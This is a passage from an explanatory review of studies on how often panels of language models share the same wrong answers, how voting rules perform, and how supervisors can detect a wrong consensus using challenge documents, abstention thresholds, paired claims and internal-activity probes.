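Chen's explanation is that a small share of questions defeats every model for some common reason. If that share is π, and each model independently fails on a share α of the other questions, the co-failure rate for m models is:

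π + (1 − π)αᵐ

With π at 5 percent and α at 30 percent, three models will all fail on 7.6 percent of questions and nine will all fail on 5.0 percent. Adding more models beyond nine makes almost no difference, because only the common failures remain. The data fit this pattern. The calculation from pairwise correlations was accurate for two models but fell further below the observed rate as the panel grew.

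Wrong answer keys or overly strict grading may account for some of the 17 failures. The best single model scored 83.6 percent, which is surprisingly low for this group of models and suggests that grading or cut-off answers may have lowered some of their scores. If nine or ten of the 17 failures had such causes, the observed rate would be close to the prediction.

### Small counts and different formats

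Chen's results on other tests also rest on small numbers of questions.

| Test | Models | All models wrong | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| Harder competition mathematics | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| GPQA Diamond, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0–3% |
| GPQA Diamond, free response | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

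The rows are not directly comparable, because adding a model to a panel can lower the co-failure rate but never raise it. One lucky guess from even the weakest model prevents a co-failure.

This matters most for the GPQA science questions. Chen found no co-failures when the models chose from four options, but ten when 18 models had to answer in their own words. Chen concludes that co-failure depends on the format of the question and not its subject. The questions were also harder without options, with average accuracy falling from 66 to 51 percent among 11 models that took both versions.

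But multiple choice also hides joint ignorance. If 18 models know nothing about a question and guess at random among four options, there is a 99.4 percent chance that at least one will be right, and with 52 models a correct guess is almost certain. The zero therefore doesn't show that every question had at least one model that knew the answer. It is also little evidence about wrong majorities, since 51 models could agree on a wrong option while one guessed correctly.

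The free-response rate also depends on the grading. Five language models judged whether each answer matched the key, and grading by majority vote gave 10 co-failures. There would have been 3 if one favorable judge had been enough to count an answer as correct, and 19 if all five had needed to agree. The rate for the full test could be higher than 12.7 percent, because the questions Chen left out for lack of complete answers tended to be harder.

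### All wrong or all the same wrong answer

Chen's 5.2 percent counts co-failures, where every model is wrong, whether or not their answers match. It is therefore an upper limit on the share of these questions where the whole panel gave the same wrong answer, and the true share could be much lower. On a free-response mathematics problem, for example, 67 models could all be wrong but give dozens of different answers, and a supervisor would immediately see that something was wrong.

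Kohli's counts distinguish items that every judge got wrong from items on which every judge gave the same wrong answer. The nine judges were all wrong on 51 items (5.1 percent), but they agreed on the same wrong label on only 29 of them (2.9 percent). On the other 22, they split between the two wrong labels. Kohli also sorts the 51 items into different groups of 29 and 22, based on how many people backed the keyed label. When a question has only two options, models that are all wrong must have given the same answer, so the distinction disappears.

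A low co-failure rate doesn't make a majority vote reliable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, for most of the questions that the majority got wrong, at least one model had the right answer but was outvoted.

Someone choosing which models to combine needs the co-failure rate, because it shows how much any combination could gain. A supervisor who accepts unanimous answers needs the shared-error floor, which is the share of questions on which the whole panel gives the same wrong answer. To estimate it, the supervisor has to check a random sample of answers.

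Choosing more varied models may improve a majority vote without making a unanimous one safer. Tieman and Markou compared five-model panels chosen for diversity with similar panels not chosen for it, at points where both answered the same number of questions. Under majority vote, the diverse panels gave 14.4 wrong answers per 100 questions and the others gave 15.4. When all five models had to agree, the difference was only 0.12 per 100, and its confidence interval included zero. Only three of the ten question sets allowed the comparison under unanimity, so a modest benefit is still possible.

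## Deciding on which questions agreement can be trusted

Two papers from 2026 reach nearly opposite conclusions about agreement between models. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Ning Liu treats a panel's agreement as a free check on its answers. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that polling models "is not a substitute for verification". Both studies used Qwen3-235B, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement. The studies differed much more in their questions, their answer formats and what they measured.

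### The case for agreement

Liu's panel had four models from different developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model solved every problem once, step by step, without seeing the others' work. Five of the seven tests were mathematics tests, ranging from school word problems (GSM8K) to two years of problems from the AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The other two were GPQA Diamond and a sample of MMLU-Pro.

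The main experiment compared two ways of choosing among 12 answers that Qwen3-235B gave to the same question. Resampling takes the most common answer, while the panel method takes the one that most of the other three models also reached. The table shows how much better the panel method did than resampling, along with the result of a simple vote among all four models' answers.

| Test | Questions | Gain over resampling, in points | Panel unanimous | Unanimous answers that were right | All four gave the same wrong answer |
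|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.5 | 93.5% | 98.5% | 1.4% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.4 | 85.0% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 7.2 | 53.4% | 92.5% | 4.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 33.3% | 100% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 6.7 | 20.0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 2.6 | 13.1% | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 2.4 | 48.0% | 70.2% | 14.3% |

The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where the panel answered six more of the 30 questions correctly. Liu reports a p-value of 0.001, but a simple sign test gives 0.016 even if the panel gained six questions and lost none. The gain on GPQA was not significant, but it rose to 6.6 points and became significant when DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied the 12 answers.

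Some of the improvement comes from adding stronger models. The four models got 70 percent right on AIME 2024 by voting. Removing either Qwen or DeepSeek raised the score to about 77 percent, while removing either Claude or Kimi lowered it, to as little as 50 percent. Liu therefore also compared mixed panels with repeated answers from each of the same four models, so that the voters on both sides were equally accurate. The mixed panels still scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the difference was between −0.8 and 3.6 points.

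The results for unanimous answers are more useful to a supervisor. On MATH-500 the panel was unanimous on 425 questions and wrong on two. All 16 unanimous AIME answers were right, though 16 answers are too few to rule out an error rate as high as 21 percent. Agreement was also informative in programming, where Liu counted two programs as agreeing if they gave the same outputs for the same inputs. When all the programs agreed, 95 percent of the panel's choices passed the tests, compared with 53 percent when they didn't all agree.

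### Predicting the shared-error floor

The last column of the table is the shared-error floor. Liu derives a formula for it:

floor = sᵐ × [(1 − a)k / k] × [((1 − a)k + 1) / (k + 1)] × … × [((1 − a)k + m − 1) / (k + m − 1)]

- *m* is the number of models and *a* is their average accuracy.
- *k* equals 1/ρ − 1, where ρ is the average error correlation between pairs of models. It is large when errors are almost independent and close to zero when the models nearly always fail together.
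- *s* is the shared-attractor rate. When a model is wrong, this is its chance of giving the one wrong answer that the other failing models also tend to give.
- *The bracketed fractions* give the chance that every model is wrong. The opening fraction is the chance that one model fails, and each later fraction is the chance that the next model fails if all the earlier ones did.

The fractions grow because the formula assumes that some questions are harder than others. Each failure makes it more likely that the question is hard, and therefore that the next model will fail too.

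Suppose four models are each right 80 percent of the time, with an error correlation of 0.3 and a shared-attractor rate of 0.6. Then k is 2.33 and (1 − a)k is 0.47. The four fractions are 0.20, 0.44, 0.57 and 0.65. Their product is 0.033, so all four models are wrong on 3.3 percent of questions. When all four are wrong, the chance that they give the same answer is 0.6⁴, or 0.13. The floor is 0.033 × 0.13, or about 0.4 percent.

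If the models failed independently, every fraction would be 0.20 and the floor would be about 0.02 percent. In 10,000 questions, the correlated panel would be unanimously wrong 42 times, while the independent panel would be unanimously wrong twice.

Answer format matters just as much, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. This makes s equal to 1 and raises the floor for the same four models from 0.4 to 3.3 percent.

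The formula's predictions were within 0.9 percentage points of the measured floors on average. For MMLU-Pro, Liu had to allow for several popular wrong answers, because the version with a single s predicted a floor of 41 percent. The formula also requires an answer key, because accuracy and error correlation can't be measured without one. A supervisor who has a few hundred marked questions can count the unanimous errors directly. The formula is more useful for estimating the floor for a larger or smaller panel, or when the sample is too small to contain any unanimous errors.

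The floors for GPQA and MMLU-Pro are probably too high. The four models' combined vote scored only 37 percent on GPQA, while Ding found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone got 63 percent of 48 GPQA questions right. On 51 percent of the MMLU-Pro questions, none of Qwen's 12 answers matched the key, which is surprising for a strong model choosing from about ten options. Liu's software may have rejected many correct answers, as it did in two of the six unanimous GPQA "errors" described earlier. If so, some of the 14.3 percent on MMLU-Pro are questions that all four models got right.

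### The case against agreement

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used only yes-or-no or true-or-false questions. They took 100 general-knowledge questions from BoolQ, 100 common-sense questions from Com2Sense, 100 forecasting questions about events after the models' training ended, and 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test. They tested five open models, ranging from Gemma-3-4B to Qwen3-235B. Each model answered each question 25 times, so a question could receive 125 votes.

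The researchers compared five rules for turning these votes into one answer:

- *Majority vote* picks the most common answer.
- *Highest confidence* picks the answer that came with the highest stated confidence.
- *Confidence-weighted voting* counts each vote in proportion to its stated confidence.
- *Prediction-weighted voting* gives more weight to answers that the models expect to be popular.
- *Surprisingly popular* picks the answer that gets more votes than the models predicted.

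None of them was reliably better than a single answer. The table shows the results for 25 answers from Qwen3-235B, the model Liu also used.

| Accuracy of Qwen3-235B | Single answer | Majority | Highest confidence | Confidence-weighted | Prediction-weighted | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 70% | 70% | 69% | 71% | 67% | 72% |
| Common sense | 76% | 77% | 73% | 72% | 69% | 75% |
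| Forecasting | 52% | 52% | 55% | 54% | 49% | 52% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 21% | 20% | 15% | 15% | 23% | 25% |

Some voting rules did help particular models. On general knowledge questions, majority voting raised GPT-oss-20B's accuracy from 74 to 80 percent, and prediction-weighted voting raised Gemma's from 61 to 70 percent. But prediction-weighted voting lowered GPT-oss-20B's accuracy to 67 percent, so someone without an answer key would not know which rule to use.

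These results challenge Liu's less than they seem to. With 100 questions, the 95 percent confidence intervals extend 8 to 10 points on either side. The gain was 7.2 points or less on six of Liu's seven tests, and a study of this size could easily miss a gain that small.

One of the worst results may also be due to a scoring error. On common-sense questions, majority voting seemed to cut GPT-oss-20B's accuracy from 63 to 39 percent. For that to happen, the right answer would have needed an average of nearly 40 percent of the votes on the questions where it lost. With votes that close, the winner should often have changed when the researchers altered the models' randomness setting, but across the four models tested, it changed on only 1.5 percent of the common-sense questions.

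### Why the "surprisingly popular" rule fails

Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed the "surprisingly popular" rule in 2017 for questions that most people get wrong. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues illustrate it by asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg). Suppose 80 percent of people wrongly say yes and expect 95 percent to do the same. The other 20 percent know the truth but expect 80 percent to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 80, or 92 percent. Since only 80 percent say yes, "no" is more popular than predicted, and the rule picks it.

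This works only if a minority knows the answer and also expects to be outvoted. The researchers found little sign of such a minority among language models. Repeated samples from one model draw on the same knowledge, and different models often make the same mistakes. The models also predicted the vote well whether or not the majority was right, so the remaining differences between predicted and actual votes may be mostly noise.

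The paper gives two accounts of how the rule did on Humanity's Last Exam, which appear to conflict but could both be true. The main text treats the rule as a failure because doing the opposite of what it recommended was right 80 percent of the time, while an appendix reports large gains from it. If the opposite was right on 80 percent of the questions, the rule was right on about 20 percent, which is much worse than guessing but better than the 5.7 percent that the researchers report for the panel on this subset.

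In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) identify a different weakness. They estimate each model's expected vote from how often the models' answers have coincided on other questions, rather than asking the models for predictions. Suppose five models, each right 80 percent of the time and otherwise independent, vote four to one for "yes". Given how often these models usually agree, the expected number of "yes" votes is 3.04. "Yes" therefore exceeds its expected count by only 0.96 votes, compared with 1.5 if the baseline is the 2.5 votes expected from guessing.

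The rule penalizes predictably popular answers, which are usually right when models are accurate. Ai and colleagues prove that if models do no worse than guessing, the right answer's average lead is never larger under this rule than under majority voting. They report that a rule built on the inverse idea beat majority voting in their tests. Their proofs don't cover the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, on which the models did far worse than guessing.

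### Questions that models had already failed

The low score on Humanity's Last Exam has a lot to do with how its makers chose the questions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that every question first went to several leading models, and only those the models failed went on to human reviewers. About 13,000 questions passed this screen, from more than 70,000 attempts, and the final exam has 2,500. The paper describes the low scores as "partially by design". A contributor's post, *Some Notes on Humanity’s Last Exam*, names the screening models as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1.

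If all the screening models answered a yes-or-no question and failed, they must have given the same wrong answer. Those earlier models had therefore already given high-consensus incorrect answers to the 35 questions that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used.

Liu's formula can show how much this matters. Suppose nine models are each right 80 percent of the time, with an error correlation of 0.3. Four of them screen yes-or-no questions, and the other five vote on the questions that all four got wrong.

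| Invented example | One model | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 80% right | 85% right |
| The 3% of questions that four other models failed | 29% right | 21% right |

The models and the correlation are the same in both rows, but voting helps on ordinary questions and hurts on the screened ones. The same reversal appears in the real data, where the five models individually averaged about 20 percent on the exam questions but scored 5.7 percent when they voted.

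Screening alone can't explain a score this low. If errors were independent, the five voting models would do as well on the screened questions as on any others. So the 5.7 percent score is good evidence that the open models share errors with the models that did the screening. It doesn't show how often shared errors occur, because the exam's makers had searched for questions that produce them.

The figure is also imprecise, since it comes from only two right answers out of 35 and has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 19 percent. Wrong answer keys could lower it further, because a question with a wrong key passes the screen whenever all the screening models answer correctly. The two open models from OpenAI did worst, at 10 and 12 percent, compared with 21 to 28 percent for the Gemma and Qwen models. This may be partly because OpenAI also made two of the screening models.

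### Question type and answer format

The results on the forecasting questions are easier to explain. Single answers were right about half the time. The models had no information about the outcomes, and combining answers can't supply knowledge that none of the models has.

The two papers disagree most directly about mathematics. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues accept that collecting many answers helps there, but they say it helps only because software can test each one. Liu's results count against this explanation, because the panel's unanimous answers on MATH-500 were almost always right even though no software tested them.

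Liu's explanation is that wrong answers scatter in mathematics, while models share misconceptions in science. The data only partly support this. On MATH-500, 78 percent of wrong answers matched the most common wrong answer, compared with 49 percent on GPQA. The floor on MATH-500 is low mainly because strong models rarely fail there. Liu's figures imply that all four models failed on less than 2 percent of MATH-500 questions, compared with nearly half of GPQA questions. On OlympiadBench, where the problems are harder, the floor was 4.0 percent, higher than on GPQA.

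Wrong answers seem to scatter more on the AIME than on MATH. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues drew 200 answers to each of 128 problems. When the most common answer was wrong, it made up 65 to 87 percent of the wrong answers on MATH, depending on the model, but only 20 to 63 percent on the AIME.

Ding also found that agreement was more informative on the AIME than on GPQA. For the two smaller GPT-4.1 models, the rank correlation between self-consistency and a correct majority was 0.47 to 0.59 on the AIME and 0.21 to 0.38 on GPQA. The number of possible answers probably contributes to this difference, since two random guesses match a quarter of the time on a four-option question but once in a thousand on the AIME.

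Agreement on multiple-choice questions can also depend on the order of the options, so a model can give the same answer repeatedly and still switch when the options are reordered. Ding put 48 GPQA questions to GPT-4.1 in the original order and two shuffled orders, drawing 50 answers per question in each order. The model settled on the same option in all three orders for only 56 percent of the questions. For GPT-4.1 mini, the figure was 35 percent, and its accuracy fell from 50 to 29 percent when the options were shuffled.

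### Models and prompts

Agreement between repeated answers from one model is weaker evidence than agreement between different models. Liu found an average error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 between models from different developers. Using different models appears to matter more than using different developers. The difference between 0.52 and 0.47 comes entirely from the 30 questions of AIME 2024, and on the other four tests in this comparison both averages were 0.49.

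Ding's audit shows that self-consistency can be misleading. In 77 percent of the audit's GPQA results, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80 percent of its samples, and 48 percent of those high-agreement answers were wrong. The error rate across all results was 52 percent, so accepting only high-agreement answers would have lowered it by only four percentage points.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models did better in a small follow-up. Ding had three Claude models answer each of 48 GPQA questions ten times. High-agreement answers were wrong 20 percent of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36 percent of the time for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus was more self-consistent than Sonnet, so greater agreement did not mean greater accuracy.

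Asking a model to reason first made its agreement more trustworthy. When GPT-4.1 mini answered GPQA questions directly, 39 percent of its high-agreement answers were wrong. When it reasoned step by step, 28 percent of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with about 62 percent of its other answers. This effect may explain part of the difference between the two papers, because Liu told the models to solve each problem in numbered steps, while Denisov-Blanch and colleagues told them to answer with a single word.

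Even weak agreement can save money. In a simulation by Ding, a rule that stops sampling once a consensus has formed needed about 20 answers per question instead of 50, without making more errors.

### Choosing an answer and trusting one

The two papers also measure different things. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues ask whether a vote produces better answers than a single model does. A supervisor may instead want to know which answers to accept, and a panel can help with that even if its vote is no more accurate than its best member.

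In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, for example, the vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5 percent alone. Weak models don't fully explain the gap, because the models also tended to fail on the same questions and choose the same wrong option. If they had the same accuracies but made independent errors, their majority would be right about 98 percent of the time, even if all the wrong votes on a question went to one option.

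Unanimous answers were much more reliable than the vote as a whole, although the researchers conclude that greater reliability has to come from better models or authoritative sources, "not from consensus". All 15 models were right on 95 of the 305 questions and all 15 were wrong on five. A supervisor who accepted only unanimous answers would have accepted 95 right ones and at most five wrong ones, an error rate of no more than 5 percent in this sample, with a confidence interval reaching about 11 percent. The other two thirds of the questions would still need another check.

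The five questions that every model failed had recognizable problems. On two, the keyed answer was an option such as "both" or "none of the above", and the models tended to choose a more concrete option instead. Of the other three, one depended on a government resolution that the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a disputed point of doctrine.

These results apply to multiple-choice questions. When the models had to write their own answers, none scored above 0.451 out of 1 for correctness, and in a sample of those answers, only 53 percent of the cited legal provisions were right. The models did worst at recalling exact facts, such as which judge wrote a ruling or which article of a recent law applied. The researchers don't report how often the written answers agreed, so the low error rate for unanimous multiple-choice answers may not apply to them.

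### Question features that affect trust in agreement

The results below come from different models and tests, so the size of one effect can't be compared directly with another.

| Feature | Trust in agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics that strong models usually solve | Higher | In *LLMs as a Jury*, 2 of 425 unanimous answers on MATH-500 were wrong |
| Harder mathematics with many possible answers | Higher, with exceptions | In the same study, none of 16 unanimous AIME answers was wrong, but 7.5% were on OlympiadBench |
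| Graduate-level science | Lower | The same panel's unanimous GPQA answers were wrong 23% of the time, including some grading faults |
| Only two possible answers | Lower | In the worked example, the shared-error floor rises from 0.4% to 3.3% |
| Other models have already failed the question | Much lower | Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report 5.7% accuracy on screened questions |
| The answer depends on events after training | None | In the same study, every voting rule did about as well as guessing on forecasts |
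| The models reason before answering | Higher | Ding found that errors among high-agreement answers fell from 39% to 28% |
| The answer changes when the options are reordered | Lower | In Ding's test, GPT-4.1 kept the same answer on only 56% of questions |
| All the answers come from one model | Lower | In Ding's audit, 48% of GPT-4.1's high-agreement GPQA answers were wrong |
| A large, varied panel is unanimous on a multiple-choice question | Higher | In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at most 5 of 100 such answers were wrong |
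| The question needs a missing document, or the answer is "both" or "none of the above" | Lower | In the same study, these account for three of the five questions that every model failed |

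## Detecting a wrong consensus when no answer key exists

Knowing which kinds of questions mislead models helps a supervisor estimate how many unanimous answers are wrong, but doesn't identify the wrong ones. In the medical system that Wang and colleagues tested, 100 of 746 immediately unanimous answers on the licensing exam were wrong. A supervisor without an answer key needs information beyond the votes to find those 100.

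### Why counting votes doesn't help

Any score that depends only on the votes gives all 746 answers the same value. Researchers usually measure how well a score finds errors by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Any vote count has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on unanimous answers, because they all tie.

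Suppose 100 of 1,000 unanimous answers are wrong, and a supervisor has time to check the 100 that a detection score ranks as most suspect. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the supervisor will find about 10 of the errors at an AUROC of 0.5, 17 at 0.6, 26 at 0.7 and 38 at 0.8, so even a fairly good score misses most of them.

Collecting more votes from the same model can make an error harder to see. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) works out the mathematics for questions with two possible answers. Repeated voting on a question favors whichever answer the model already tends to give. If the model answers a question correctly 30 percent of the time, a majority of 25 votes will be correct only about 2 percent of the time.

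Votes from earlier rounds can reveal a wrong consensus better than the final vote does. Wang and colleagues tested a system that takes eight answers from Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. If the answers differ, the system searches a medical library for documents on the disputed points and asks again, for up to eight rounds. It stops as soon as the vote is unanimous, so the final vote is the same for every question that reaches agreement and separates right from wrong answers barely better than chance (AUROC 0.51). Agreement in the first round separates them better (AUROC 0.68). Answers that were unanimous from the start were wrong 13 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for those settled in the fourth round.

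The system's instructions probably contribute to late, unreliable agreement, because from the second round on they tell the model to answer "towards lower entropy", which amounts to asking it to converge. The researchers built a score from 34 measurements of how the votes and searches developed, but it raised the AUROC only from 0.68 to 0.70. Answers that were unanimous from the start have no earlier disagreement to measure.

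### Comparing the reasons

Samples with the same answer may contain different reasons for it. Wang and colleagues expected the reasons to match when a model has learned the correct answer, and to vary when it has learned a misconception and must generate a new justification each time.

To test this, they used a fixed rule to extract the concluding sentences from each of the eight explanations. A classifier then estimated the probability that each conclusion implied each of the others. The score is:

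support = average over all pairs of min(eᵢⱼ, eⱼᵢ)

Here eᵢⱼ is the probability that conclusion i implies conclusion j. If one conclusion implies another with probability 0.9 but the reverse implication has probability 0.4, the pair counts as 0.4. Eight explanations make 28 pairs.

The score needs no further answers from the model, but it is weak. Its AUROC on unanimous answers was 0.59 on the licensing exam and 0.61 on the medical part of MMLU-Pro. One likely reason is that the extraction rule often keeps a sentence that merely restates the answer. In the paper's example about an antibody, the extracted sentence states only that option C is the most accurate description. Eight such sentences will support one another whether or not the reasoning behind them is consistent.

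Wrong answers can also come with consistent reasons. In one of the paper's cases, a patient developed pneumonia after a week in hospital with a stroke. All eight samples gave *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia caught outside hospital, as the cause. All eight explanations relied on that same assumption, and none took the hospital stay into account.

### Challenging the answer with opposing documents

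The researchers' second test looks for evidence against the unanimous answer. The model writes two to four search queries meant to challenge it, and the system retrieves up to eight documents from its medical library. The model then answers again for each of the eight samples, with the documents in view. It is instructed to take the challenge seriously but to change its answer only if the evidence warrants it. The score is the share of the eight new answers that match the original.

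In the pneumonia case, the model searched for common causes of pneumonia in hospitalized stroke patients. After reading the results, it switched to *Staphylococcus aureus*, the keyed answer, in all eight samples. The researchers attribute the correction to renewed attention to the hospital stay, since the documents contained nothing unusual.

That outcome was not typical. A consensus counted as overturned if most of the eight new answers differed from it. Across three sets of medical questions, the challenge overturned 14.0 to 26.5 percent of wrong consensuses and 3.3 to 5.5 percent of right ones. Wrong consensuses were several times as likely to be overturned, but at least 73 percent of them remained.

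On the licensing exam, the challenge overturned 14 of the 100 wrong answers and about 27 of the 646 right ones. About a third of the overturned answers were wrong, so a supervisor had reason to check them. But 86 of the 705 answers that were not overturned were also wrong, an error rate of 12.2 percent, only slightly below the original 13.4 percent. Replacing each overturned answer with the new one would have lost about 27 right answers and corrected at most 14 wrong ones.

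The researchers repeated the test on the exam with parts of it changed:

| What the model saw when answering again | Wrong answers overturned | Right answers overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing documents and an instruction to reconsider | 14.0% | 4.2% |
| Opposing documents and a neutral instruction | 12.0% | 3.6% |
| Unrelated documents and an instruction to reconsider | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| The instruction to reconsider, with no documents | 0% | 0% |

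The content of the documents clearly caused most of the changes. Asking a model "are you sure?" in this form achieved nothing. But models differ in how easily they abandon an answer. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 54 percent of its wrong consensus answers in one test, but also up to 28 percent of its right ones.

So many errors may survive because the same model writes the queries and judges the results. A model that has overlooked a detail may not search for it, and a model with a firm misconception may dismiss documents that contradict it. In the fat necrosis case, most of the models also kept the wrong answer after receiving a report with evidence for and against every option.

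The share of samples that kept their answer had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.73, depending on the model and the test. Combining it with the comparison of reasons gave 0.69 on the exam. The average probability the model assigned to the words of its own answers takes much less compute and did almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.68 among the unanimous answers. Adding it to the other two signals raised the AUROC to 0.73. The opposing-documents test took a median of 114 seconds per question, on top of the 72 seconds the system needed to answer.

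All eight votes in this study came from one small model, so the results show how to question a model's agreement with itself but may not carry over to a panel of different models. The questions were also all multiple choice.

### Setting a limit on the error rate

A supervisor using a suspicion score still needs a threshold for acting on it. Wang and colleagues therefore turned their score into a rule for *abstention*, withholding an answer and passing the question to a person or another process. Two numbers describe such a rule: *coverage*, the share of questions the system answers, and *selective risk*, the error rate among those answers.

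Marked answers are needed to set the rule, but not to apply it. The researchers randomly split the unanimous answers in half, chose a cut-off using one half and tested it on the other. They tried 20 cut-offs, from answering the least suspect 5 percent of questions to answering all of them. For each one, they counted the errors among the answered questions and calculated how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate exceeded the limit. Among the cut-offs for which this probability was low enough, they chose the one that answered the most questions.

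The test is strict because trying many cut-offs makes it easier for one to pass by luck. With an error limit of 15 percent and about 205 answered questions in the calibration half, the test would allow roughly 15 errors, or 7 percent. This keeps the chance of choosing a cut-off whose true error rate is above the limit to at most 5 percent.

With that limit, the rule answered 55 percent of the unanimous questions on average, and 9.0 percent of those answers were wrong. At those rates, it would answer about 413 of all 746, 37 of them wrongly, and refer the other 333 to a clinician. The clinician would have to review all 333 to find the 63 wrong answers among them, which are nearly two thirds of the errors.

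The 15 percent limit is easy to meet, since answering every unanimous question would have produced an error rate of 13.4 percent. After the researchers added more calibration questions from the same exam, the rule could also meet a 10 percent limit. At that limit, it answered only 22 percent of the unanimous questions, and 6.5 percent of those answers were wrong.

The guarantee holds on average for questions like those used to set the rule, but not for every kind of question. Among 42 emergency-medicine questions with unanimous answers, 26 percent of the answers were wrong, and the rule's error rate on those it accepted was 19 percent, above the limit. When the researchers pooled questions from two medical tests to set one rule, no cut-off passed at any limit they tried.

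### Looking for contradictions

A supervisor can also ask models questions whose answers must be consistent with each other. Gorbett and colleagues developed a test of this kind for two models that judge whether claims are true. Their formula, given earlier, splits the rate at which both models accept the same false claim into the overlap expected from independent errors and the extra overlap from correlation. For probes, which read a model's internal activity, the expected overlap averaged 5.4 percent of false claims and the extra overlap averaged 3.7 percent. But a supervisor can't calculate either part without knowing which claims are false.

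The paired-claim test avoids this problem by giving each model a claim and its opposite separately. One example pair is "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." Exactly one must be true, so a model that accepts both has made a mistake. If both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one, and the supervisor can tell without doing the arithmetic.

| Both models' verdict on "smaller" | Both models' verdict on "larger" | What the verdicts prove |
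|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | Both models accepted a false claim |
| Accept | Reject | Nothing, though both are right |
| Reject | Accept | Nothing, though both are wrong |
| Reject | Reject | Both models rejected a true claim |

The paper's example has 100 such pairs. Both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The test therefore proves that the models share errors on at least 6 percent of the pairs, although the real figure is 10 percent. It misses the other 4 pairs because the models reject the true claim in those, so they don't contradict themselves.

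Gorbett and colleagues prove that no analysis of the verdicts alone can find those four. If the other claim in a pair were the true one, the verdicts would stay the same, but a shared error would become a shared correct answer. Any method that tells the two apart must assume something about the models or use information beyond the verdicts.

The Dawid–Skene method (1979) estimates error rates from patterns of agreement, using the common assumption that errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. When models share errors, the method tends to count their agreement as evidence of accuracy. In a test using models' text answers about film reviews, the method's estimated maximum for shared errors was below the actual rate for 51 of 78 pairs of models.

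The paired-claim test catches fewer shared errors when models answer consistently. Across 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, it caught 71 to 98 percent of shared false acceptances in the models' text answers, depending on the set of claims. But the models tended to answer "yes" to everything, which produces many contradictions. After the researchers adjusted for this tendency, the test caught 30 to 78 percent. With one kind of probe, on yes-or-no questions about short passages, it caught only 5 percent. In 73 percent of cases there, both models consistently treated the true claim as false and the false claim as true.

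This is a serious limitation, because training models to be consistent makes the test less useful without necessarily making the models more accurate. The models in the fat necrosis case might well have passed the test. If they judged that the cancer had spread, they would probably have rated "the lesion is malignant" as true and "the lesion is benign" as false.

The test requires valid pairs and one extra question per claim for each model. If both claims in a pair are true, models that accept both are correct, but the test will count their answers as a shared error. Someone therefore has to check the pairs, especially if a language model wrote them.

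Choosing models from different families reduces the rate at which both accept the same false claim by less than a percentage point at best. Correlation accounts for only about half of that rate, and the models' own error rates account for the rest. Choosing the least correlated pair can even make the rate worse. On a set of simple factual statements, both models in that pair accepted 4.9 percent of the false claims, compared with 0.6 percent for the best pair, because the less correlated models were also less accurate.

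### Reading models' internal activity

The paired-claim test estimates how many errors two models share, but doesn't identify the consistent ones. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the internal activity of both models, using labeled examples of claims that both accepted. It had an AUROC of 0.82 on new claims from the same dataset. On the simple factual statements, checking the most suspect 10 percent of accepted claims would find 78 percent of the false ones.

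The detector did much worse when the researchers trained it on four datasets and tested it on a fifth, with its AUROC falling to about 0.65. On the factual statements, checking the 10 percent of accepted claims it rated most suspect found only 38 percent of the false ones, down from 78 percent. For some pairs of models, it ranked claims in nearly the reverse of the right order, with an AUROC as low as 0.11, so a supervisor would have done better to choose claims at random.

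A detector that used the internal activity of only the better of the two models did slightly better than one that combined both, and a probe trained only to tell true claims from false ones reached 0.90. The experiment therefore found no signal specific to shared errors. A good enough reading of one model's judgement about the truth detects shared errors along with other errors.

A simpler score measures the two probes' uncertainty. Each probe gives a number from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the boundary between false and true. If the probes give a claim 0.90 and 0.55, the less certain one is only 0.05 above the boundary, so the claim is suspect. This score had an AUROC of 0.71 or 0.77, depending on the type of probe. It needs no examples of shared errors, although training the probes requires labeled claims. The same calculation with the models' own yes-or-no probabilities was less reliable, with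 an AUROC of 0.53 on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions.

### Errors that one model always repeats

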